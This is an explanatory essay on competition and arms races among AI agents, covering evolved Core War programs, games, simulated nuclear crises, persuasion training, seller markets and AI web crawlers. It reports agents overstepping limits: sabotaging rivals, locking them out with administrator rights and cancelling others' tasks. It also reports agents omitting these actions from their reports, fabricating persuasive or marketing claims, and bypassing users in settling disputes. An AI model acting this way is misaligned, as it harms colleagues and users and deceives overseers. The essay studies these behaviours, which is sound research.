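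Biologists call this pattern *Red Queen dynamics*. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen named it in 1973 after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) explains that a species has to keep evolving because its enemies do, yet on average its fitness relative to them stays the same. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) gives the example of trees competing for light. Each tree gains by outgrowing its neighbours, so they all grow taller. On average they get no more sunlight than before, and they use much more of their resources to reach it.

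Dawkins and Krebs argue in *Arms races between and within species* that species competing for the same resource tend to diverge into separate niches rather than enter an arms race. Arms races are more likely when one side lives at the other's expense, as a parasite does, or when members of one species compete with each other, as males do for mates.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek game was an early demonstration of an arms race between AI agents. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and gave seekers the opposite reward. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders started locking the ramps away. The researchers expected the race to end there, but by 380 million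 games the seekers had learned to ride into the shelters on top of boxes. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too. The researchers doubt that this arena allows any further stages.

### Programs that fight for one computer

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied an arms race between programs written by a language model. The programs, called warriors, play *Core War*, a 1984 game in which they share the memory of one simulated computer. Any warrior can overwrite any part of that memory, including another warrior's code. It kills a rival by writing an instruction that stops the rival when the rival runs it, and the last warrior running wins.

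Each battle awards a fixed total of points, divided over time among the warriors still running. In a battle between two warriors the total is 2, so each scores 1 if both survive to the end. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. A warrior therefore gains from its rival's death as well as from its own survival.

The race works as a loop:

1. The researchers start with a single warrior.
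2. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. A search program looks for the one that does best in battle against all earlier winners.
3. That warrior joins the list of opponents, and the next round begins.

Earlier winners never change, so a new warrior doesn't face a rival that is adapting at the same time.

The search method, MAP-Elites, preserves variety within each round. It sorts warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use. A new warrior replaces an old one only if it belongs to the same cell and scores higher. A mediocre warrior with an unusual approach can therefore survive long enough to become the basis for a better one. When the researchers put all the warriors into one cell, the search found weaker ones, especially in later rounds.

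#### Specialists and generalists

The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, producing 294 specialists. For 283 of the human warriors (96.3%), at least one specialist won or tied, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of them. The 96.3% figure is high partly because the search had evolved one specialist to beat each human warrior.

The researchers then ran the full loop 96 times, starting from a different human warrior each time, and tested the winners of each round against 317 human warriors. The share of these that the winners beat or tied rose over the rounds, and one warrior reached 84.5%. More rounds also mean more searching, so the changing opponents may not account for all of the improvement.

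Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, although their code did not. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. Change within a run should slow anyway, because each new opponent makes up a smaller part of a growing list, but that doesn't explain why separate runs converged.

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had eight language models rewrite competing programs over tournaments of 15 rounds. When a model played the same opponent in several tournaments, its programs became less similar with each round. This need not contradict the Core War result, because *CodeClash* compared the text of the programs, which can differ even when the programs play alike. The text didn't converge in Core War either.

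### What are the agents rewarded for?

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) evolves written rules instead of programs. Three "Blue" agents start with rules for cooperating and three "Red" agents with rules for free-riding. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can pay money into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among all six. An agent gets back only 25 cents for each dollar it pays in, so free-riding is profitable unless other agents punish it. Punishing costs an agent 30 cents for every dollar it takes from the offender.

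In every generation, a language model revises Blue's rules and then Red's, each time to raise that side's score against the other's latest rules. Over 30 generations, Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782. Blue led at first, but Red had caught up by generation 18. The two sides also ended almost level when the researchers made the pool grow by 20%, 100% or 200% instead.

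The researchers call this an arms race, but it ended in cooperation. In this game, each side's score is

0.3 + 0.5 × (use of the pool) − 0.2 × (free-riding within the side).

Under the formula, both sides can reach the maximum score of 0.8 together, and neither gains from outscoring the other. The formula even rewards Red for giving up free-riding. Their combined score rose from 0.55 at the start to 1.56 at the end, so one side's gain wasn't the other's loss. Near parity probably means that both sides got close to the maximum. But the formula may not describe the scoring exactly, because Red's reported scores reach 0.823 in another version.

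In that version, Red earned rewards only for lowering Blue's score and started with hostile rules. Blue's score averaged just 0.198.

#### Rewarding the lead

The study's other experiment gives clearer evidence about what starts a race. Two teams of three agents move around a grid collecting wood, stone and gems for their own building projects, and they can attack or rob each other. The Blue team kept a fixed set of cooperative rules, while the Red team started with rules that put sabotage first, and those rules then evolved.

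When the search rewarded Red only for its own score, no arms race developed. Red could have attacked Blue, but its reward gave it no reason to, so it turned to building. Blue's score stayed between 0.65 and 0.73 and was almost uncorrelated with Red's (+0.088).

The researchers then rewarded Red for its score minus Blue's, so lowering Blue's score by a point was worth as much to Red as raising its own by a point. When they let both sides evolve under this rule, Blue led by an average of 0.18 over the first 12 generations, and Red led by an average of about 0.11 over the other 18.

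Rewarding Red for its lead over the fixed Blue team didn't improve its position. It trailed Blue by 0.27 on average, compared with at most 0.24 from generation 7 onward under separate scoring. Its own score also fell, from 0.49–0.60 to 0.21–0.46 in the seven generations the study lists. Red seems to have given up productive work for attacks that did too little damage. This resembles the contest model, in which agents that care only about their margin spend twice as much.

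These results come from single runs, and each score is based on only two simulated games, so small differences could be noise. Separate scoring doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In pilot runs where both sides evolved under it, both scores fell toward zero within 15 generations.

### How do agents respond to a rival's progress?

A prize for finishing first also gives competitors a reason to get ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to such a prize. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing AI. In each round, a player moved 1 step by choosing Safe or 1.5 steps by choosing Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front when the race ended won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

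Choosing Unsafe also brought a higher payoff in each round, but a winner who had chosen it could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

A race of nine rounds, the average length, shows how strong the temptation is even when the maximum risk is 90%:

| Choices | Expected payoff, player 1 | Expected payoff, player 2 |
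|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 |
| Player 1 chooses Unsafe once | 99.4 | 8.6 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 6.8 | 6.8 |

A single Unsafe round puts player 1 half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize, and adds only a 10% risk of losing everything. If both players keep answering Unsafe with Unsafe, they end up tied again and much worse off.

Participants often chose Unsafe even at the highest risk, and about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their rival's behavior mattered more. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers hadn't planned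 to test either effect, so both findings need confirmation.

#### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the game with language models. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

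The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano, it was the size of its lead or deficit. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of rounds when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe in 63% of rounds when leading and 50% when last. A rival's progress can therefore make a model more or less aggressive, depending on the prompt.

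The models may not always have understood the race. In a test of understanding, Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that was not part of the comparison, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

Reading a rival's code doesn't necessarily help an agent compete either. In one *CodeClash* experiment, Yang and colleagues let models read their opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 99% of rounds, but its share of wins fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 did so in only 13% of rounds, and its share rose by 7.8 points.

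### How races end

Dawkins and Krebs describe four possible outcomes. One side may drive the other extinct, or it may reach its own best position and keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point where neither gains from a small change. Or the race may repeat in cycles.

Agents that adapt only to their latest rival often go in circles. In Core War, a game between programs called warriors, A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found 77% fewer such cycles when each new warrior had to face as many as ten earlier winners rather than only the latest. Facing older opponents makes it harder for an agent to win with a trick that an earlier agent could already beat.

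The two sides of an arms race can also take turns leading while both keep improving. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), some language models set problems and others learn to solve them. The problem-setters pulled ahead when their problems were too hard, the solvers caught up, and this pattern repeated during training. Both sides could have been improving throughout.

An arms race can also change course as the drawbacks of escalating grow. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which bacteria at first became more resistant to a virus, and the virus became more infectious. As the drawbacks of resistance grew, this escalation gave way to a continual turnover of different kinds of defence and attack.

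More competitors make the lead less secure. In *CodeClash*, the winner changed from one Core War round to the next 48% of the time with six players and 18% with two. Part of that difference is due to chance, since winners picked at random would change 83% of the time with six players and 50% with two, but the lead was less stable with six players even after allowing for this.

One side is more likely to dominate when it has better information. In the grid game, Kumar, Singh and colleagues let Red see what all six agents did while Blue saw only its own team. Red led in 25 of 30 generations and finished 0.415 ahead. When both sides could see everything, Blue led for most of the run, but Red finished 0.267 ahead.

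The rules of the game can also hold an attacker back. In another version, Blue's rules were again held fixed, but an attack by a lone agent succeeded only 5% of the time, down from 25%. With a teammate next to the target, it succeeded 60% of the time. Red rarely coordinated, and its average deficit grew from 0.27 to 0.66. But the evolved attackers were weak to begin with. In the game's original version, a 20-line program the researchers wrote by hand killed every Blue agent by turn 8, and no evolved rules came close. A more capable attacker might also overcome the new rule.

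### Skill or waste?

Agents' scores against each other can't show whether they are improving, because the scores stay the same whether both sides improve equally or neither does. Baker and colleagues therefore gave their hide-and-seek agents five other tests, such as remembering where they had started or building to a plan. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did only slightly better than both comparison groups on three of the five tests. Much of what they had learned was useful mainly for hide-and-seek.

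Core War gives better evidence of useful skill, because later warriors did better against human-written programs they hadn't evolved to beat. That skill may still be of little use outside Core War.

*CodeClash* shows how a race can produce a lot of work and little progress. The models created new files at a nearly constant rate from round to round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model overall, created more than 30 files per tournament and never used 18 of them again. It checked whether its changes worked in only 56% of rounds, which was the highest rate of any model. After losing a round, it won the next less than a third of the time, compared with 71% of rounds overall. Part of that drop is expected, because a model loses more often to strong opponents and then faces the same opponent again. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may learn more from a defeat.

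One way to separate skill from waste is to ask what the effort would be worth without the rival. A tree in an open field gains nothing from the extra height it needed in a forest, and a hider with no seekers has no reason to lock the ramps. The agents in the public-goods game, however, would still benefit from having learned to contribute.

Kumar, Singh and colleagues point out that people can read Red's evolved rules and use them to test whether new cooperative agents withstand an attack. They also warn that others could misuse the same rules.

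## Do agents with clashing instructions escalate or settle?

In the grid game, Red evolved attacks because the researchers rewarded it for hurting Blue. Even without that reward, agents can start attacking each other within hours when no outcome can satisfy all their instructions.

Anthropic tested this in August 2026, after seeing similar behavior in real use. Three copies of one Claude model each had a virtual machine, and a fourth machine ran an application's Python backend. Each copy had to move that application to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At most one could succeed, and none knew about the others at the start. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

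### From interference to sabotage

The agents got in each other's way because each was following its own instructions, but every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals', and the sabotage became more aggressive over time. They repeatedly shut down each other's programs, disguised their own programs as something harmless or as another agent's, and disabled each other's accounts.

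They could do this because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. One Mythos Preview agent considered taking away its rivals' administrator rights and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that possible harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Some ended in passivity, when all but one agent refused to continue. Others ended in a truce, when all three agents agreed on a way to resolve the conflict, and the rest never settled.

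In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left written apologies, removed their harmful programs, explained the clash and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly".

### Which models made peace?

With Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a few trusted partners, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

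The 98% describes only how the runs ended. Mythos agents often locked their rivals out first, and in some runs they later reversed the lockout and made peace. A company whose system the agents fought in would still have had to deal with the damage done in the meantime. All 120 runs also used the same situation, so the figure is a precise estimate for that one conflict but much weaker evidence about others.

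Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, because they can also use force sooner. It blames the worst escalations on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report testing it directly, for example by reminding the older models that their rivals might have instructions too. It also doesn't say whether it trained Mythos 5 to settle conflicts like this one.

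### Letting a test decide

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents proposed a tournament. They compared how well the application performed in each language, and the winner got to keep the codebase.

The contest model shows why all three might agree to this. Three equal rivals who fight over a prize of 100 expect a profit of 11.1 each. A fair test that uses no resources gives each a one-in-three chance of the prize, worth 33.3. If the test is unfair, any agent with more than about an 11% chance of winning still does better by accepting it than by fighting. If the Rust agent has a 76% chance and the others have 12% each, all three gain by accepting the test, but almost all of the gain goes to the Rust agent.

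The choice of test can therefore decide the winner. One agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, reasoned that Rust would probably win a comparison and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", that is, choosing a measure for the result it will give. Performance is an objective measure, but so is the time a team needs to change the code, which might have favored another language.

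In that example, the Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed the codebase to the Rust agent. Nobody could enforce the deal, as with the vending agents' $2.15 agreement. An agent that cared only about its own instruction would have had a reason to resume fighting after it lost. These agents didn't, so they must have also cared about something else, perhaps keeping their word or keeping the system working.

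But their users had asked for Go and TypeScript, and may have had reasons that a speed test doesn't measure, such as a team that knows only one of the languages. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, raises this problem in its title. Two of the three users were bound to be disappointed whatever happened, but the tournament left them without a say in the decision.

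*MPAC* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents that work for different people, explains why the agents lacked the authority to settle their dispute with a tournament they invented themselves. When nobody is in charge of all the agents, resolving a dispute requires an agreement between the people they work for, a policy agreed in advance, or an arbiter those people accept.

Continuing to fight would not have been faithful to the users either. Anthropic gives the example of asking an agent to buy shoes, which implies unstated limits on size and price. Someone who asks for a move to Rust presumably doesn't want colleagues locked out of their accounts. An agent that stops and asks a person respects both the instruction and its unstated limits. Anthropic counts both stopping to ask and holding a tournament as truces, and doesn't report how many of Mythos 5's truces were of each kind.

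### Simulated nuclear crises

Models have been much less willing to give ground in simulations that make them enemies from the start. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. There were 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

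At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. A deadline works like a known last round, and a player who is still behind when it arrives is certain to lose. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of other details in the scenarios.

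The two sides had little misunderstanding to clear up, because these prompts described them as leaders of hostile powers, sometimes with a taste for risk. In some scenarios, the prompts also included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Every game had a winner, so a player that gave ground risked losing. Anthropic's agents had a task but no assigned enemy, and they could discover that their rivals were not hostile.

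The adversarial roles didn't always lead to escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing, even though one was slowly losing territory. This must have been the only one of the 21 games without tactical nuclear use.

Models seem more restrained when they only advise. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in standalone multiple-choice questions. In questions about a crisis or conflict, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. They rarely chose actual use. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, at 1.9%.

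Part of the gap arises because one rate is per choice and the other is per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, 46% of games would include at least one. That is still far below 95%, so the roles, the interaction between players or the choice of models probably mattered too.

Neither result should be taken as a fixed trait of the models. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the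 same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

### Would other models fight too?

Anthropic tested only its own models, and always three copies of the same one. Copies may agree more easily because a proposal that seems reasonable to one will probably seem reasonable to the others. They may also escalate together, much as Anthropic's agents did when they flooded a job queue.

At least the first act of aggression isn't peculiar to Claude. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models from six developers tasks that needed something already in use, such as a graphics processor, disk space or a meeting room. Across 268 such conflicts, the agent finished its task and the existing task failed in 44.5% of runs. For example, GPT-5.5 shut down a running program to free a processor, and Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book its room.

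Telling agents not to affect existing tasks made this less common but didn't stop it. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

Every case had a built-in conflict that the agents had the power to win, so the 44.5% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. The existing task was an ordinary program or booking that couldn't fight back or negotiate. The experiment therefore shows how conflicts start, but not whether a mixed group of models would settle them. A model that tends to make truces might do badly against one that uses the pause to lock it out.

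### Would it help to know about the others?

Anthropic's agents had to work out that they had rivals, and they guessed wrong about the rivals' motives. Telling them in advance seems an obvious remedy. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tried this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), with pairs of coding agents that had separate requests for the same software. In the hardest cases, the two requests called for conflicting changes to the same code, but a single solution could satisfy both.

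A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded in 62% of these cases. Two agents given one request each, and unaware of each other, produced code that satisfied both requests in only 16%. Telling an agent that another one existed made no significant difference. Letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and used more computation. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but some read messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

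Knowing about another agent isn't enough when the difficulty is combining two pieces of work. It might help more in Anthropic's experiment, where much of the trouble came from agents mistaking a colleague for a saboteur. An agent that knew their instructions clashed could raise the problem before touching the shared machine, but it could also use the warning to lock the others out first.

### Can agents leave the decision to a person?

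Many of Anthropic's agents asked for a human to intervene, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone answered. If a manager had been available, the fight might have ended at the first sign of interference, provided the agents asked before they retaliated.

Agents can also make an appeal to a person part of the contest. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for different people compete for a place on a team. In four runs, Alice's and Carol's agents stopped competing and left the decision to a manager, Mary. Neither woman wanted to work with a colleague named Bob, which gave both a private reason to avoid the other team. In one exchange, their agents agreed to keep both claims open and to give Mary "no reasons in writing, mine or yours".

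That protected the two women's privacy, but it meant Mary had to settle the dispute without knowing what it was about. In all four runs, the agents predicted how she would rule, and those predictions influenced whether and how they took the dispute to her.

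## What happens when AI systems compete for users and for data?

Agents that compete for one machine mainly damage each other's work. When AI systems compete for an audience or for web pages, outsiders bear more of the harm, such as users who believe a false claim or website owners who pay to serve the same page repeatedly.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social-media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article they were given.

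GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and every character gave its thoughts on them and picked one. The researchers then used these reactions to train the model in one of two ways:

- *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce the pitch that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning behind it. The losing pitch is thrown away.
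- *Text feedback* does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two pitches. The model can then learn which parts of a pitch worked.

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. It counted an election statement or news post as disinformation if the text contained any number that wasn't in the source. One trained model, for example, raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. This test misses false statements without numbers. For sales, GPT-4o judged whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, which is a looser test than whether the pitch matched the product description. When the researchers labelled 100 messages by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 88.

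### What do the percentages mean?

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The two numbers in each pair measure different things. The 6.3% means that the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's in 56.3% of comparisons, when an even contest would give 50%. The 14.0% is a relative increase in something that was rare to begin with. Each test used 1,024 messages, so the percentages translate into small counts:

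| Reported increase | Share of messages before training | Share after training | Extra messages per 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing, 14.0% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 3 |
| Election disinformation, 22.3% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 13 |
| Social-media disinformation, 188.6% | 1.66% | 4.79% | 32 |

If we treat the messages as independent, three extra deceptive pitches could easily be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one for elections about one time in four. Only the social-media increase is clearly too large to be due to chance. The variation El and Zou report measures only how consistently GPT-4o judged the same messages three times.

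Two of the pairs also combine results from different training runs, and only the social-media pair describes a single trained model. Llama's 6.3% gain in sales came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised its deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing came from text feedback. The 4.9% gain in votes was Llama's, but the 22.3% increase in disinformation was Qwen's, and Qwen gained only 2.4% in votes from the same training.

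Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, though the size of the increase varied. In the exception, Llama's social-media posts won more often after training, while their disinformation fell by 15% or 29%, depending on the method. Winning an audience and misleading it don't always go together in the other cases either, since Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive without becoming noticeably more popular.

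#### Would real people react the same way?

El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the result with the simulated audience. This suggests that the model's persuasive skill also works on people. It doesn't show that deception caused the preference, since only a few of the pitches were deceptive.

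Neither audience could check a pitch against the original product description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more and penalise made-up claims.

The results also depend on the simulated audience. With details such as age, education and income in place of the biographies, deceptive marketing still rose by an average of 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

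### Does it take a rival?

El and Zou attribute these changes to competition, but both pitches in training came from the same model. The method is similar to ordinary training on people's preferences between two drafts. It rewards a message only for beating the other one, much as the researchers in the grid game rewarded Red for its lead, but El and Zou did not compare the results with those of a model trained to persuade without a rival.

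Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) come closer to that comparison in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen models to play a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by another model, with no defence lawyer arguing the other side. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved.

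The smaller model raised a juror's belief in conviction from 10% to about 59% before training and 96% after. The trained models also averaged more than six fabricated claims per trial, up from about one before training. A reward for persuasion can therefore encourage fabrication even without a competitor.

Some of these fabrications may not have been deliberate. Models from later in training were worse at recognising the same fabrications when asked whether the claims were true. Training a model to spot fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest. The best results came from telling it which strategies were acceptable, showing it some honest examples and penalising dishonest tactics.

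### Sellers that only want to be chosen

Competition can also distort what agents say even when they aren't trained on the outcome. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up a market in which some agents wrote descriptions of real data-collection tools and other agents chose among them. Ten tools competed to answer 360 questions about products on Amazon, and ten more competed on Instagram. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would succeed.

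Each seller saw a real sample of its own tool's output, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers had picked each tool. The only objective in its prompt was to be selected more often. Over 19 rounds of rewriting, all five seller models claimed that their tools returned more kinds of data than the original descriptions listed, including some that the tools usually failed to return.

This did buyers little harm with four of the models. Buyers' success rate never fell by more than seven percentage points, and it often rose because longer feature lists helped them identify the better tools. The final Amazon descriptions from sellers built on Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, contained an average of 4.7 claims that the sellers' own samples contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models.

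The Gemini sellers also copied successful descriptions until the descriptions looked much alike. Buyers then picked the first tool on the list in 61–79% of cases. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from almost 90% to about 30%, hardly better than the 28% expected from random choice. The best tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 11%. A database of seller contacts that could answer none of the questions won customers when its seller described it as a product scraper.

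Unlike a standard arms race, this one had clear winners among the sellers, but they were often the ones with the worst products.

The sellers had no memory of earlier rounds and no obvious way to punish a rival that exaggerated, so the restraint of the other four models probably came from the models themselves, not from fear of retaliation. This restraint may not protect buyers in a market with different models. Every market in the experiment used one model for all ten sellers, so the results don't show whether honest sellers would keep their customers against dishonest ones.

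The incentive to exaggerate can resemble the prisoner's dilemma. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) studies brands that want language models to recommend them. Claims of authority, such as made-up clinical evidence, helped a brand about as much as an extra 0.17 points in its product rating. Because these claims cost nothing to write, every brand has a reason to make them.

In a shorter rerun, the Gemini sellers exaggerated much less when the prompt included one more sentence, which asked sellers to claim only what their tools return. But the vendor writes that prompt and may prefer to leave the sentence out. Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace could instead publish its own records of what each tool returns.

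#### Agents that lie from the start

In some contests, agents already deceive so often that competition can hardly raise the rate. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts, with GPT-4o acting as the client. Even when the prompt didn't mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84–94% of single-round bids. In the version that permitted deception, Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after it revised its own strategy once, and it made more false claims per bid. GPT-4o also judged which claims were false, though the researchers report that its judgements agreed closely with people's.

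#### When nobody pays for accuracy

Users can also lose out when no agent is trying to mislead them. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their prompts, answer arithmetic questions. Agents that ran out of money were replaced by new ones whose prompts were altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. The agents had no information about how the market worked or whether their answers were right.

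In one market, every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each token of text cost 1 unit. An agent that worked through a problem in 300 tokens therefore lost 200 units, while one that guessed quickly could make a profit. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. In another market, text was free but agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose to 94%. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy drifted up to 67%, so rewriting prompts can't explain the fall to 10%.

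A market in which right and wrong answers earn the same is an extreme case, but it resembles one in which users can't tell them apart. Users who can check an answer can switch to a competitor if it's wrong, so accuracy has commercial value.

### Who pays for a crawler's visit?

AI companies that compete for users also need data to train their models and answer questions. Much of it comes from *crawlers*, programs that visit websites and copy their pages.

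Suppose a repeat visit to a web page is worth 0.1 cents to the crawler's company because the page may have changed. The visit costs the company 0.02 cents and the website 0.3 cents. The company gains 0.08 cents, but the company and the website together lose 0.22 cents. If ten companies do the same, the website pays 3 cents to serve one page ten times. A company that skips the visit saves the website only 0.3 cents, and its rivals end up with fresher data. The agents that flooded a shared job queue had a similar incentive.

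Search engines used to send websites visitors in return for crawling them. IT-Online describes a study by Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, which found that Google crawls a site about 14 times for each visitor it sends. If each crawl cost the site 0.3 cents and each visitor were worth 5 cents, the site would spend 4.2 cents per visitor and come out ahead. With a crawler that visited 100 times for each visitor it sent, the site would spend 30 cents and lose money. Cloudflare explains that crawlers collecting training data work like search crawlers but don't offer sites the same benefit.

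AI systems may also compete with websites for the same readers. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI-written summaries reduced the number of visitors its search engine sent to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure used for the estimate.

#### The load on Wikipedia and other shared sites

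Bandwidth use at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has risen 50% since January 2024, and the foundation attributes most of the rise to bots. Much of the increase came from programs collecting images for AI models, according to a staff account reprinted in The Signpost (2025). The bots crawl everything they can reach, including the foundation's bug tracker and the site where programmers review code.

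Bots are also more expensive to serve than people. Many readers want the same popular pages, so Wikimedia keeps copies of them near its readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which more often have to come from the main data centres. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (2025) gives Wikimedia's estimate that bots account for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. By those figures, a bot's page view is more than three times as likely as a person's to be expensive. But the estimate covers all bots, not only those used by AI companies.

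Other public collections report similar trouble. New York University's Engelberg Center surveyed 43 online collections at museums, libraries and similar institutions. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. The center warns that institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to respond.

### From polite requests to paid access

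Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but crawlers can ignore it. By September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains were using a service from Cloudflare (2025) to say in it that they didn't want their content used for training. Publishers told Digiday that such requests have limited use if nobody can enforce them.

In July 2024, Cloudflare began offering a stronger defence, a single button that blocked all AI crawlers. Fortune (2024) describes it as useful but blunt, because a site might want to admit some crawlers, such as those from companies that pay for a licence or cite the site in their answers.

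A block works only if the site recognises the crawler, which gives companies a reason to disguise theirs. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using disguised crawlers on sites that had blocked its declared ones. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

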